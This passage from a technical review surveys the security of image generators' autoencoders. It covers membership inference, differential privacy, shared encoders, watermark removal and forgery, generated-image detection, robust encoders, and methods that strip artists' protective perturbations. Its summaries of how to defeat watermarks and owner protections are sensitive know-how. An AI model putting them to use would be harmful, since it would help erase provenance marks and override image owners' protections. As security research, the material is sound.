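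In one way, a fixed encoder would be a better place to hide data than a classifier. Further training gradually damages hidden data, and developers avoid retraining an encoder once a denoiser depends on its latents.

### Changing the weights before release

Both teams suggest rearranging the weights as a possible defence. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weight matrices of two successive layers, and let s be a function that the network applies to each number separately between them. For any permutation matrix P, which only changes the order of numbers,

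W₂ s(W₁x) = W₂Pᵀ s(PW₁x).

Reordering the network's neurons doesn't change what it computes, but the weights are no longer where the attacker expects them. This would suit a fixed encoder well, because its latents would stay the same and existing denoisers would still work. However, the file would no longer match its published hash. Neither team tested the defence, and an attacker who expected it might be able to recover the original order.

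Fine-tuning has greater drawbacks. The fine-tuning that damaged the hidden brain scans also lowered a clean model's Dice score from 77.0 to 75.8. Fine-tuning an encoder would also change its latents, so developers would have to fine-tune it before training the denoiser.

### Membership inference on autoencoders

Training can also leave unintended traces of the training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular example was in a model's training set. The answer can itself be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the training set has the same disease.

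Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, devised such a test for VAEs. It relies on the fact that an autoencoder tends to rebuild its training pictures a little more accurately than new ones. For a picture x, the score is

score(x) = −(1/N) Σ_i ‖D(z_i) − x‖,

where each z_i is a random draw from the distribution that the encoder gives for x. A higher score means a smaller average error, which suggests that x was in the training set. *Assessing Differentially Private Variational Autoencoders under Membership Inference* (2022) describes the test with N = 300 draws.

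Hilprecht and colleagues mixed equal numbers of training pictures and unseen ones, then labelled the half with the highest scores as training pictures. On small VAEs trained on handwritten digits, clothing or small colour photographs, the labels were right 57% to 99% of the time, depending on the data, compared with 50% for guessing. They also considered a hypothetical regulator who has two sets of pictures and must identify which one a company used for training. Accuracy was close to 100%, because small differences add up over many pictures.

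Anyone who downloads a public autoencoder can run this test. But the autoencoders of large generators learn from far more pictures, so they should memorise less about each one. A plain picture that the model never saw may also score higher than a detailed one from the training set. An attacker could correct for this by comparing the error with that of another autoencoder that hadn't seen the picture. There appear to be no published results from either version of the test on a large latent generator's autoencoder.

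The same gap exists for image tokenizers. *ICAS* (2025) tests whether an image was used to train a generator that predicts image tokens, but it targets the network that predicts the tokens, not the tokenizer.

Text tokenizers leak information about their training data. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger vocabularies leak more, and *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) found that none of the defences it tested reduced the attack to random guessing. However, much of that leakage comes from rare strings copied from the training text into the vocabulary. An image codebook contains learned vectors rather than pieces of pictures, so these results are weak evidence about image tokenizers.

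### Leakage from the denoiser

Most evidence on latent diffusion models concerns the denoiser. In *Privacy-Preserving Low-Rank Adaptation against Membership Inference Attacks for Latent Diffusion Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to a small set of pictures by training a few added weights. An attack could tell whether a picture was in that set with 82.27% accuracy, and their defence reduced this to 51.97%, close to guessing. The encoder stayed fixed during the adaptation, so this leakage came from the added weights.

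The encoder can still help an attacker find leaks in the denoiser. In Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, the attacker uses the public encoder to compute a picture's latent, then measures the size of the denoiser's prediction,

‖ε_θ(E(x), t)‖.

An overfitted denoiser predicts little noise near a latent it trained on, so a small value suggests membership.

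In a follow-up, *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (Rao, Qu and Moyer, 2025), the same researchers found that the decoder also matters. Pictures were generally easier to identify as members if small changes to their latents caused large changes in the decoded image. For each latent number z_i, they measured this effect as

influence_i = ‖∂D(z)/∂z_i‖²,

and left the 40% of numbers with the least influence out of the attack. On a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on the COCO photo collection, with a false alarm rate of 1%, the attack then found 49% of the training pictures instead of 30%. On a denoiser trained from scratch on ImageNet with Stable Diffusion's public autoencoder, it found 7.8% instead of 3.9%. The choice of autoencoder can therefore affect how much a denoiser leaks, even if the autoencoder itself reveals nothing about its own training data.

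These results probably overstate how much a large autoencoder would leak. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) explains that existing attacks do much worse on pretraining data than on the small sets used for fine-tuning, because models memorise pretraining data less. *Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) looked for copied training images in the output of generators with different encoders. The generators with continuous latents produced the images closest to the training data, but the study found no sign of exact copies in models trained on 78,000 chest X-rays.

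### What differential privacy covers

Differential privacy limits how much any single training example can affect the trained model. Let A be a training procedure, and let X and X′ be two datasets that differ by one example. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε is the privacy budget, not the noise in a diffusion model, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, including one person's picture can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is much weaker. Developers usually achieve differential privacy with DP-SGD, which caps each example's effect on every training step and adds random noise.

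Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *DP-LDMs*, applied this to latent diffusion models. They trained the autoencoder and denoiser on public images without privacy protection, then kept the encoder fixed and used DP-SGD to train about a tenth of the denoiser's weights on private images. *Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) also trains the autoencoder on public data without privacy protection.

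The decoder doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee in this arrangement. *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling* (Bayrooti, Esteves and colleagues, 2026) explains that any computation on a private result stays private as long as it doesn't use the private data again. A decoder trained only on public pictures meets this condition.

But the guarantee covers only the pictures used in the private training, not those used to train the encoder. Suppose a hospital trains an autoencoder on its scans in the ordinary way, then trains a denoiser on the same scans with ε = 1. Publishing the encoder may leak information about any of those patients. The denoiser's guarantee also fails, because removing one patient's scan would change the encoder and therefore every other patient's latent, while DP-SGD limits only the effect of that one patient's own latent. *DP²-VAE* (2022)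 warns more generally that private fine-tuning may not give a valid guarantee if the earlier training used private data without protection.

#### The cost of a private or public encoder

The hospital could train the encoder with differential privacy too. *Differentially Private Data Generative Models* (2018) did this and notes that publishing such an encoder doesn't compromise privacy. But if the encoder uses a privacy budget of ε₁ and the denoiser uses ε₂, the guarantee for the whole system is ε₁ + ε₂. To stay within a total of 10, the hospital might give each part 5. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, reducing the denoiser's budget from 10 to 5 worsened the FID from 8.4 to 13.4, and adding noise to the encoder's training would probably worsen it further.

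Training the encoder on public images avoids this problem, but the encoder may then work less well on private images. Liu and colleagues used a model trained on ordinary photographs to generate images of tissue samples. A classifier trained on the generated images was 85.4% accurate on real ones, compared with 91.1% for an earlier method that works directly on pixels. But the earlier method's classifier may have been pretrained, so the encoder may not explain the difference.

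Bayrooti and colleagues compared three private methods on celebrity portraits, all with fixed, publicly trained encoders. DP-LDM applies Liu and colleagues' method to Stable Diffusion. The other two methods predict discrete tokens, and one of them, DP-Wavelet, uses private training only for the coarse structure of each picture. The table shows FID scores.

| Training on the portraits | DP-LDM | DP-LlamaGen | DP-Wavelet |
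|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 86.5 | 54.5 |
| Without privacy | 25.7 | 32.5 | 18.2 |
| ε = 10 | 22.9 | 63.7 | 22.2 |
| ε = 1 | 25.9 | 74.2 | 39.4 |

DP-LDM seems to perform almost as well with privacy as without it. But measured by LPIPS, its pictures were hardly any closer to the real portraits after training, with or without privacy. Bayrooti and colleagues take this as a sign that the model adapted little to the new data, in which case the added noise would have done less harm.

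"Public" data can also include pictures of people who never agreed to their use. The Stable Diffusion model in this comparison learned from the 5.85 billion captioned images in LAION-5B, and the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the people in them. If a portrait is in both the private and public sets, the guarantee limits only what the model learns from the private copy.

Differential privacy also wouldn't reliably stop someone from hiding data on purpose. DP-SGD's guarantee assumes that the starting weights don't depend on the private data, and an insider who writes scans into those weights breaks that assumption. The noise DP-SGD adds might still damage the hidden scans, but Thellier and colleagues didn't test their attack against DP-SGD.

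## What does it mean for security that many models share one encoder?

An attack prepared on a public encoder can work against every model that uses the same weights, even if the rest of the model is secret. Many current generators share encoders but often use different decoders. This matters because attacks mainly exploit the encoder, while the traces that help people recognise generated images come from the decoder.

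### Which models share an encoder

The oldest family comes from Stable Diffusion, whose versions 1 and 2 use the same encoder with different decoders. madebyollin lists two more decoders for the same latents: Stable Video Diffusion's, which has added layers to prevent flicker, and one trained by OpenAI that is about ten times the usual size. According to *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026), DALL·E 3 uses a decoder of this second kind, but outsiders can't confirm that the service runs the exact version OpenAI released.

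Image and video models can share an encoder too. For Qwen-Image, Alibaba's Qwen team froze the encoder of the video model Wan-2.1 and retrained only the decoder for still images (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*, 2025). The team has since trained its own autoencoder, which Zhang, Li and colleagues describe in the *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). Qwen-Image-2.0 uses an intermediate version of it.

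Stability AI and Black Forest Labs published the autoencoders they trained for Stable Diffusion 3 and the FLUX models, so other developers can use them. In 2026, several chose the one from FLUX.2. *Lens* (2026) and *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) present image generators that use it, and *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses a fine-tuned version. *ReFlowSET* (2026) uses it to turn satellite radar images into optical ones, a task for which other recent methods had used Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder. *i1* (2026) compared three autoencoders and found that FLUX.2's had the most balanced results. These developers chose it for image quality and training speed. When such comparisons lead more developers to choose the same autoencoder, a single attack can reach more models.

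Several commercial services, including ShuttleAI and BigModel, also give the public access to their autoencoders, according to *A Crack in the Bark* (Lin and Juarez, 2025). The paper notes that the most popular way to fine-tune a diffusion model changes only the denoiser, so a private fine-tuned model often still has a public encoder.

A company's images can strongly suggest which autoencoder it uses, even when the company doesn't name it. *AEROBLADE* passed pictures from three early versions of Midjourney through three public autoencoders. Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder reproduced at least 99.5% of them more accurately than the other two. Pandey tried eight autoencoders and matched 91% of Midjourney v5 pictures to Stable Diffusion 2's, compared with 95% of Stable Diffusion 2's own pictures. Midjourney may have used a copy or close variant of that autoencoder, but it hasn't published its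 design, and Pandey draws no conclusion about which one it used.

### Why one attack can reach many models

Suppose two services use the same encoder E, and let G₁ and G₂ stand for everything that each service does after encoding a picture. If an attacker finds a picture x′ for which E(x′) ≈ z, then

G₁(E(x′)) ≈ G₁(z) and G₂(E(x′)) ≈ G₂(z).

An attacker needs the shared encoder E to find an adversarial input x′, but doesn't need the generators G₁ and G₂. Both generators learned from latents that E produced, so the latent z that E computes from x′ should represent much the same picture in each. A backdoor in a widely copied encoder would likewise spread to the models that use it.

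The attacker still can't predict exactly what each service will do with z. A service may also resize or compress an uploaded picture before encoding it, which could spoil the attack.

Results on protective perturbations fit this reasoning but don't prove it. As in Xue and colleagues' tests, *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found that perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 or 2.1 remained strong on the other two versions. The three versions share an encoder, but their denoisers are also similar, and this attack targets features inside the denoiser. Watermarks provide clearer evidence because their detectors have to run the encoder and give measurable scores.

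### The Tree-Ring result

Tree-Ring, one of the semantic watermarks described earlier, hides a set of rings in the spatial frequencies of the starting noise. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) reported nearly perfect detection on unaltered pictures, and the watermark survived most ordinary edits, such as rotation and compression.

Lin and Juarez tested whether an attacker could remove the watermark without access to the denoiser. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to stand in for a secret commercial model. The attacker had its public autoencoder and thousands of its watermarked pictures, but not its other weights or the watermark's key.

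The table shows the detector's ROC-AUC, the same measure as the AUC in earlier sections. This is the chance that the detector gives a random watermarked picture a higher watermark score than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table also shows how many watermarked pictures the detector caught when limited to wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked ones.

| Autoencoder available to the attacker | ROC-AUC | Watermarks caught |
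|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.993 | 96.8% |
| The target's own | 0.153 | 3.9% |
| Stable Diffusion XL's | 0.540 | 12.5% |
| A 16-channel autoencoder | 0.774 | 48.6% |
| None, attack based on pixels | 0.743 | 48.5% |

When the attack used the target's own autoencoder, it changed the pictures imperceptibly but made the detector perform worse than chance. The detector's AUC was 0.153, which means it scored an unmarked picture higher than an attacked one in about 85% of pairs. The service can't fix this by reversing the detector's decisions, because it would then miss the watermarks in unattacked pictures.

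The last row shows that an attacker with no autoencoder could already lower the score to 0.743, so the autoencoder accounts for only part of the drop from 0.993 to 0.153. The 16-channel autoencoder gave the attacker no advantage over having none. When Lin and Juarez applied the watermark to a model that generates pixels directly, the score under attack was similar, at 0.786.

The result for Stable Diffusion XL is harder to interpret. Lin and Juarez think the attack partly worked because the model's autoencoder is a fine-tuned version of the target's, but madebyollin says Stability AI retrained it from scratch. If madebyollin is right, an attack may partly carry over between autoencoders that have only a similar design and training. The attack also damaged the pictures more with this autoencoder than with the target's.

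Keeping the denoiser secret doesn't protect a check that depends on a public encoder. Lin and Juarez expect the same weakness in any watermark that leaves a distinctive mark in the latents, but they tested only Tree-Ring.

### Does the encoder have to match exactly?

An earlier benchmark, *WAVES* (2024), suggested that some watermarks are easier to defeat when the attacker has the watermarked model's encoder. It tested an attack that moved the latents of watermarked pictures as far as possible from where they started. The Tree-Ring detector caught 45% of watermarks on average when the attacker had the model's own encoder, but 89% and 93% with two others, one of them Stable Diffusion XL's. The attack barely affected the two other kinds of watermark tested, whichever encoder the attacker used. *WAVES* advised developers of watermarked models not to use public autoencoders.

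Lin and Juarez's attack targeted the watermark itself, which may explain why it still had some effect with Stable Diffusion XL's autoencoder. The two studies measured detection differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

Forged watermarks are further evidence that a partial match can be enough. A forger makes a picture that a company's detector wrongly attributes to that company. For each forgery in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024), the attacker had only Stable Diffusion 2.1 and one watermarked picture from the target. The table shows how many forgeries the target's detector accepted on the first attempt.

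| Target model | Gaussian Shading | Tree-Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 98.3% | 89.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| PixArt-Σ | 93.4% | 87.5% |
| FLUX.1 | 65.6% | 12.8% |

The more similarly two autoencoders behaved, the better the forgeries worked. They worked least well on FLUX.1, which has a different autoencoder, but its denoiser is also very different, so the autoencoder may not be the only reason. Even on FLUX.1, the Tree-Ring detector accepted 12.8% of forgeries at a setting that should wrongly accept only 1% of unmarked pictures.

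Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, argue that a mismatch sets a limit on how good a forgery can be. For an attacker who recovers R bits of information, they give the smallest possible distortion as

D_min(R) ≥ D_irr + σ² · 2^(−2(R − I_pen)).

Here σ² is the variance of the latents, D_irr measures how differently the attacker's and target's models interpret the same picture, and I_pen is the information lost because of that difference. As R grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but D_irr remains, so more computing power can't make the forgery perfect. Lee and colleagues use the remaining distortion to flag forgeries before the watermark check.

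However, the 2024 results show that an imperfect forgery can pass a watermark check. The formula also adds D_irr, a measure of information, to a squared error, so it works better as a qualitative argument than as a way to calculate how safe a private model would be. And D_irr depends on the whole model, so sharing an encoder reduces only part of the mismatch.

### How shared decoders help identify generated images

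The decoder also leaves traces in every image it produces, which defenders can use. Suppose a generator turns a latent z into the picture D(z). If the encoder recovers roughly the same latent, then

D(E(D(z))) ≈ D(z).

A generated image comes from the autoencoder's decoder, so passing it through the autoencoder again changes it very little. A photograph usually changes more. *AEROBLADE* uses this difference to detect generated images and needs no training. On seven generators, its mean average precision was 0.992, where 1 is perfect. *Detecting AutoEncoder is Enough to Catch LDM Generated Images* (2024) trained a detector on photographs and their reconstructions. The detector recognised generated images without having seen any in training.

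Pandey found that these traces are specific to the exact decoder. The test used unprocessed pictures and a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of photographs. The last column gives the results for a closely related version of the autoencoder.

| Generator | Caught with its own decoder | Caught with a related version |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5% | 21.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0% | 26.0% |
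| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.0% | 16.0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100.0% | 7.0% |

Pandey first tested the wrong version for Stable Diffusion XL and found the right one only after the test failed. An investigator who doesn't know which version a generator uses could easily make the same mistake.

The first three rows also show that attackers benefit from a shared encoder and defenders from a shared decoder. Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 have the same encoder, so an attack on one can carry over to the other, but a test built for one model's decoder misses most pictures from the other. A developer who adopts a public encoder and trains a private decoder therefore leaves the model open to attacks on that encoder and makes its pictures harder for outsiders to identify. DALL·E 3 may be an example, since the test identified no more than 35% of its pictures with any of the eight autoencoders.

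#### Errors on processed pictures

Most pictures online have been resized or compressed, which weakens the traces. Pandey also trained detectors on photographs and their reconstructions. A mild blur cut one detector's success rate from 88% to 61%. On a collection of pictures from the web, the better of the two main versions caught 49% of generated images, compared with 84% for a detector trained on 162,000 generated images. Combining that version with the other detector raised the rate to 87%, so the traces still add some information.

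These detectors also raise false alarms. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of photographs, *AEROBLADE* flagged 48% of slightly blurred ones, because blurred pictures are easier to reconstruct. Demchenko and colleagues showed that people can also evade the detectors. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found that perturbations made to fool a detector for one generator usually fool detectors for others.

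#### Tracing a picture to its generator

Defenders can also use the traces to work out which model made a picture. *How to Trace Latent Generative Model Generated Images without Artificial Watermark?* (2024) found that the error from one pass through the autoencoder wasn't enough for this, and used a slow search for the best latent instead. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AEDR*, pass the picture through the autoencoder twice and compare the two errors:

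t = ‖D(E(x)) − x‖² / ‖D(E(x₁)) − x₁‖², where x₁ = D(E(x)).

A picture from the model under test changes little in both passes, and t is close to 1. Any other picture changes more in the first pass than in the second, so t is larger. Correcting for the picture's texture makes the test more accurate.

In tests on Stable Diffusion XL, AEDR recognised all 500 of the model's pictures and wrongly attributed to it between 1 and 15 of every 500 pictures from other models. AEDR did worse with FLUX, wrongly attributing 117 of 500 Stable Diffusion XL pictures to it.

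AEDR can't tell apart pictures from two models that use the same complete autoencoder. A picture with traces of FLUX.2's autoencoder could have come from FLUX.2, Lens or any other model that adopted it unchanged. Sharing an autoencoder therefore lets one test detect pictures from many generators, but makes it harder to tell which generator made them.

*Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made tracing more reliable on processed pictures by comparing the two errors separately for coarse and fine detail. Across seven generators and 35 conditions, such as compression, blur and cropping, its average AUC was 0.879, compared with 0.815 for AEDR. The average reached 0.965 with sample pictures from the competing generators, which an investigator may not have.

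### Private and varied encoders as a defence

Lin and Juarez suggest training a private autoencoder as a short-term defence. Their results support this, since an attacker with an unrelated autoencoder did no better than one with none. The weights have to be new, though, because hiding the use of a public autoencoder offers little protection when the pictures can reveal it.

Developers who train their own autoencoder would have to pay for that training, but their denoiser would still work on small latents, so they would lose less of latent diffusion's cost savings than Lin and Juarez say. The greater risk is that the new autoencoder makes the generator worse. When Black Forest Labs trained the same kind of generator on latents from different autoencoders, its FID (lower is better) was 7.7 with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and 10.1 with FLUX.1's, even though FLUX.1's reconstructs images much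 more accurately. The company did not improve on Stable Diffusion in both generation and reconstruction until FLUX.2. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* describes an in-house autoencoder that learned faster at first but produced flawed text and images, so the developers switched to FLUX.2's.

Keeping an encoder private also prevents outside checks. Users could find the odd bright spot in Stable Diffusion's latents because they had the encoder. With a private model, outsiders can't compare the encoder with an official copy to look for tampering, or run the exact-decoder test on the model's pictures. The developer could run the test for them and return only a yes or no, which would reveal less than publishing the weights, but the public would have to trust the developer's answers about its own pictures.

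Developers could instead publish their autoencoders but train them independently. Outsiders could still inspect them and test for their traces, and an attack on one would be less likely to work on the others. But an attacker could download a particular model's encoder and use it to attack that model, which would be harder if the encoder were private.

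## Can the encoder be made robust, and who gains if it is?

Many attacks on a fixed encoder work because a small change to a picture can move its latent a long way. In 2025, researchers retrained Stable Diffusion's encoder so that its latents move less, with little apparent effect on image quality. The retraining protects whoever runs the model but also weakens the protective perturbations that artists and photographers rely on.

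### How smoothness limits an attack

Mathematicians measure this kind of sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖E(x₁) − E(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖

holds for every pair of pictures. If L = 2, a change of size 3 moves the latent by at most 6, whoever designed the change. A smoother encoder has a smaller L. An encoder that gave every picture the same latent would be perfectly smooth and useless, so developers have to balance smoothness against keeping pictures distinct.

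Even when the encoder's Lipschitz constant L is small, an attacker can still move the latent a long way, because faint changes to many pixels add up. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 16/255 lets each colour value change by about 0.063. Over the 786,432 values of a 512 × 512 picture, the total change, measured as Euclidean distance, can reach 0.063 × √786,432 ≈ 56. With L = 1, the latent could then move by up to 56, or about 0.43 for each of its 16,384 numbers if the movement were spread evenly.

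### Early work on smoother autoencoders

In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) attributed early VAEs' vulnerability to encoders that behave like lookup tables. If an encoder adds almost no noise to its latents, training doesn't prevent neighbouring latents from representing completely different images. Willetts and colleagues added a penalty that encourages the latent variables to be independent of one another, which also made the encoder noisier. This made attacks harder but reconstructions worse. Using several layers of latents recovered much of the lost quality.

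Others trained encoders directly on attacked images. *Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020) describes a method that finds the small input change with the largest effect on the latent, then trains the encoder to reduce that effect. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) adds a similar term to the usual VAE loss. *Variational Autoencoders* (2021) found that adding random noise to the data gives some control over the encoder's Lipschitz constant. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021) covers a method that penalises large gradients between the input and the reconstruction.

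None of these methods guarantees a particular level of robustness. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021) obtained a guarantee by fixing the Lipschitz constant of every layer, which limits the constant of the whole network to at most their product. They used three-layer networks on small images of digits and clothing. Constants between about five and ten were useful, while smaller ones damaged the reconstructions too much and larger ones made the model no more robust than an ordinary VAE.

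The guarantee is weak even for these small networks. With constants of 5, the formula covers changes of only about 2 per pixel on the 0–255 scale, if they are spread evenly over a digit. For changes that small, it guarantees only that the reconstruction will change by less than 0.29 per pixel, on a 0–1 scale, at least half the time. The problem is worse in deeper networks because the layers' constants multiply. If each of 30 layers had a constant of 1.5, the product would be about 190,000.

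### SRL-VAE

*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) retrains Stable Diffusion's encoder on attacked pictures, without the guarantee. The researchers call the result SRL-VAE and describe it as the first adversarial training method designed for VAEs. The earlier work makes that claim doubtful, but they did apply adversarial training to a large autoencoder that existing denoisers depend on.

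Each training step has two parts. The first looks for a perturbation δ that spoils the reconstruction as much as possible:

max R(x + δ), where R(x + δ) = ‖D(E′(x + δ)) − x‖² + λ LPIPS(D(E′(x + δ)), x), subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ 8/255.

E′ is the encoder in training, and λ sets the weight of LPIPS, the learned measure of visual difference. The second part then changes the weights of E′ to lower

R(x + δ) + α [ ‖μ′(x) − μ(x)‖² + ‖ln σ′²(x) − ln σ²(x)‖² ].

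Here μ and σ² are the original encoder's mean and variance for the clean picture, and μ′ and σ′² are the new encoder's. The first term trains the encoder to reduce the perturbation's effect on its output. The term weighted by α keeps the latents of clean pictures close to their original values, so the existing denoiser can still use them. The decoder stays frozen. Training on 100,000 pictures took about seven hours on four GPUs.

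#### Image quality

The new encoder reconstructed clean pictures slightly better by most measures. On the COCO photo collection, PSNR rose from 23.68 to 24.46 decibels and reconstruction FID fell from 8.79 to 7.92, although LPIPS worsened from 0.14 to 0.15. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to adversarial training, but they didn't train another encoder on clean pictures for the same length of time, so the extra training alone might explain it.

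Without the α term, PSNR rose further, to 26.55, but FID worsened to 15.46. The reconstructions were closer to the originals pixel by pixel but looked less natural as a set.

They also trained two generators from scratch, one with each encoder. The FID was 91.27 with the new encoder and 91.54 with the old one. Both scores are very poor because training lasted only ten passes through ImageNet, so this test could easily miss a difference that would appear in a fully trained model.

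#### Resistance to attacks

To test the encoder against poisoning, the team fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 pictures, some altered with Nightshade. With the original encoder, the attack worked even when few pictures were poisoned. With SRL-VAE, the attack's success rate stayed low as the share of poisoned pictures rose, and also when the team raised the perturbation budget to 15, nearly twice the budget used in training.

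They then used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit 100 photographs carrying protective perturbations. The table compares these edits with edits of the unprotected originals. A lower FID and a higher CLIP similarity mean the perturbation had less effect.

| Perturbation | FID, original encoder | FID, SRL-VAE | Similarity, original encoder | Similarity, SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | 221.1 | 68.4 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
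| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Lee and colleagues could have made the encoder even more robust, with some loss of quality on clean pictures. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the PSNR of reconstructed PhotoGuard pictures from 27.2 to 28.4 decibels, compared with 19.7 for the original encoder.

These results don't show how well SRL-VAE withstands an attacker who knows about it. Glaze is a closed tool, so its perturbations can't have targeted the new encoder, and the team doesn't report recomputing the other perturbations to target it. The team does show that the latent varies more smoothly when a picture changes along two random directions, but an attacker would search for the most damaging direction.

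A robust encoder may also leave the denoiser open to attack. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) concluded that the denoising process was the most vulnerable part of the model, but later evidence indicates that attacks on the encoder cause most of the damage. If both parts can be attacked, securing the encoder would shift attacks to the denoiser, which is probably a harder target.

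### The conflict with image owners

All four perturbations in the SRL-VAE tests come from tools made for image owners. An operator sees Nightshade as poisoning a model and PhotoGuard as breaking an editing service, while an owner sees both as ways to stop other people from using pictures without permission. The encoder responds to the same pixel changes in either case, so making it robust against sabotage also removes an artist's protection.

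Timing also puts a picture's owner at a disadvantage, because the owner has to choose a perturbation before posting the picture, while anyone who downloads it can choose an encoder afterwards.

#### Adapting the autoencoder to protected pictures

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, adapted the autoencoder specifically to test how long protections last. They added small sets of trainable weights to Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder and left its original weights unchanged. They trained the added weights to lower

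‖D(E(x_p)) − x_p‖²,

where x_p is a protected picture. The protected picture looks almost the same as the original, so an autoencoder that reconstructs it properly must have a latent that describes what a person sees. The method doesn't need the unprotected original. It also doesn't make the encoder smooth in general, because it trains only on the protected pictures at hand.

The team then trained DreamBooth on protected portraits of five people from each of two collections. The table shows results for one of them, CelebA-HQ. The score multiplies the share of generated pictures with a detectable face by the similarity of those faces to the real person, so a higher score means the protection worked less well.

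| Protection | Original autoencoder | Encoder and decoder adapted | Encoder only | Decoder only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Mist | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Glaze | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| MetaCloak | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Average of nine protections | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

Adapting only the decoder made almost no difference, which supports the view that these protections work by distorting the latent. Peng and colleagues also trained models to memorise single pictures, and found the denoiser learned distorted latents about as well as clean ones. Their score tables don't include models trained on unprotected portraits, so it isn't clear how much of the protection remained.

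#### A different encoder and a different editor

In March 2026, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, tested two ways of cleaning protected pictures without having any protected pictures to train on. The first, VAE-Trans, retrains only the encoder. Given a picture with random noise η added, the new encoder learns to produce the latent that the original encoder gives for the clean picture:

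min ‖E′(x + η) − E(x)‖².

The frozen decoder then turns the latent into a cleaned picture. The second method, EditorClean, adapts a FLUX editing model to redraw the same scene without the noise.

They protected pictures with six methods aimed at Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a budget of 16, and ran 2,100 edits. The table gives the FID between edits of the protected or cleaned pictures and edits of the originals. The first row shows how much each cleaning method changes the edits of unprotected pictures.

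| Protection | No cleaning | JPEG | VAE-Trans | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 14.4 | 26.7 | 19.3 |
| DiffusionGuard | 53.5 | 28.7 | 25.9 | 19.9 |
| AdvPaint | 78.8 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 21.1 |
| Score distillation | 42.6 | 38.9 | 30.6 | 22.2 |
| Mist | 71.8 | 47.2 | 33.6 | 29.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 69.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| AdvDM | 60.4 | 49.8 | 39.6 | 24.5 |

Both methods did as well against DiffusionGuard as they did on unprotected pictures, but PhotoGuard and Mist kept some effect. With the budget halved to 8, VAE-Trans scored between 25 and 28 against all six protections, about the same as on unprotected pictures.

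VAE-Trans shows that a small change to the encoder is enough to make the protections fail, largely because they had been fitted to the original weights. They worked nearly as well on Stable Diffusion 2.0 as on 1.5, as expected, since the two versions share an encoder. VAE-Trans's training used only random noise, so there is no reason to think the new encoder would withstand a perturbation designed for it.

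Zhao and colleagues also gave protected pictures to five other editors, including Seedream, Qwen-Image and ChatGPT-4o. All five edited them about as well as unprotected pictures, although the evidence is a few examples. But newer editors can still be disrupted. When the team computed three of the protections directly on Step1X-Edit, one of the five, the protections severely distorted its edits. An owner would have to know which editor someone will use, or find a perturbation that works on all of them.

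The researchers conclude that owners shouldn't rely on perturbations alone, and recommend combining them with records of where a picture came from and with enforcement by the platforms that host or edit it.

#### Protections designed to survive cleaning

In September 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed AntiPure, a protection designed to survive a common cleaning method. In this method, a pixel-based diffusion model adds a little noise to the picture, then removes it together with the perturbation. AntiPure is the fine-texture attack on a pixel-based denoiser described earlier. It leaves flaws in the cleaned picture, which a generator trained on such pictures then reproduces.

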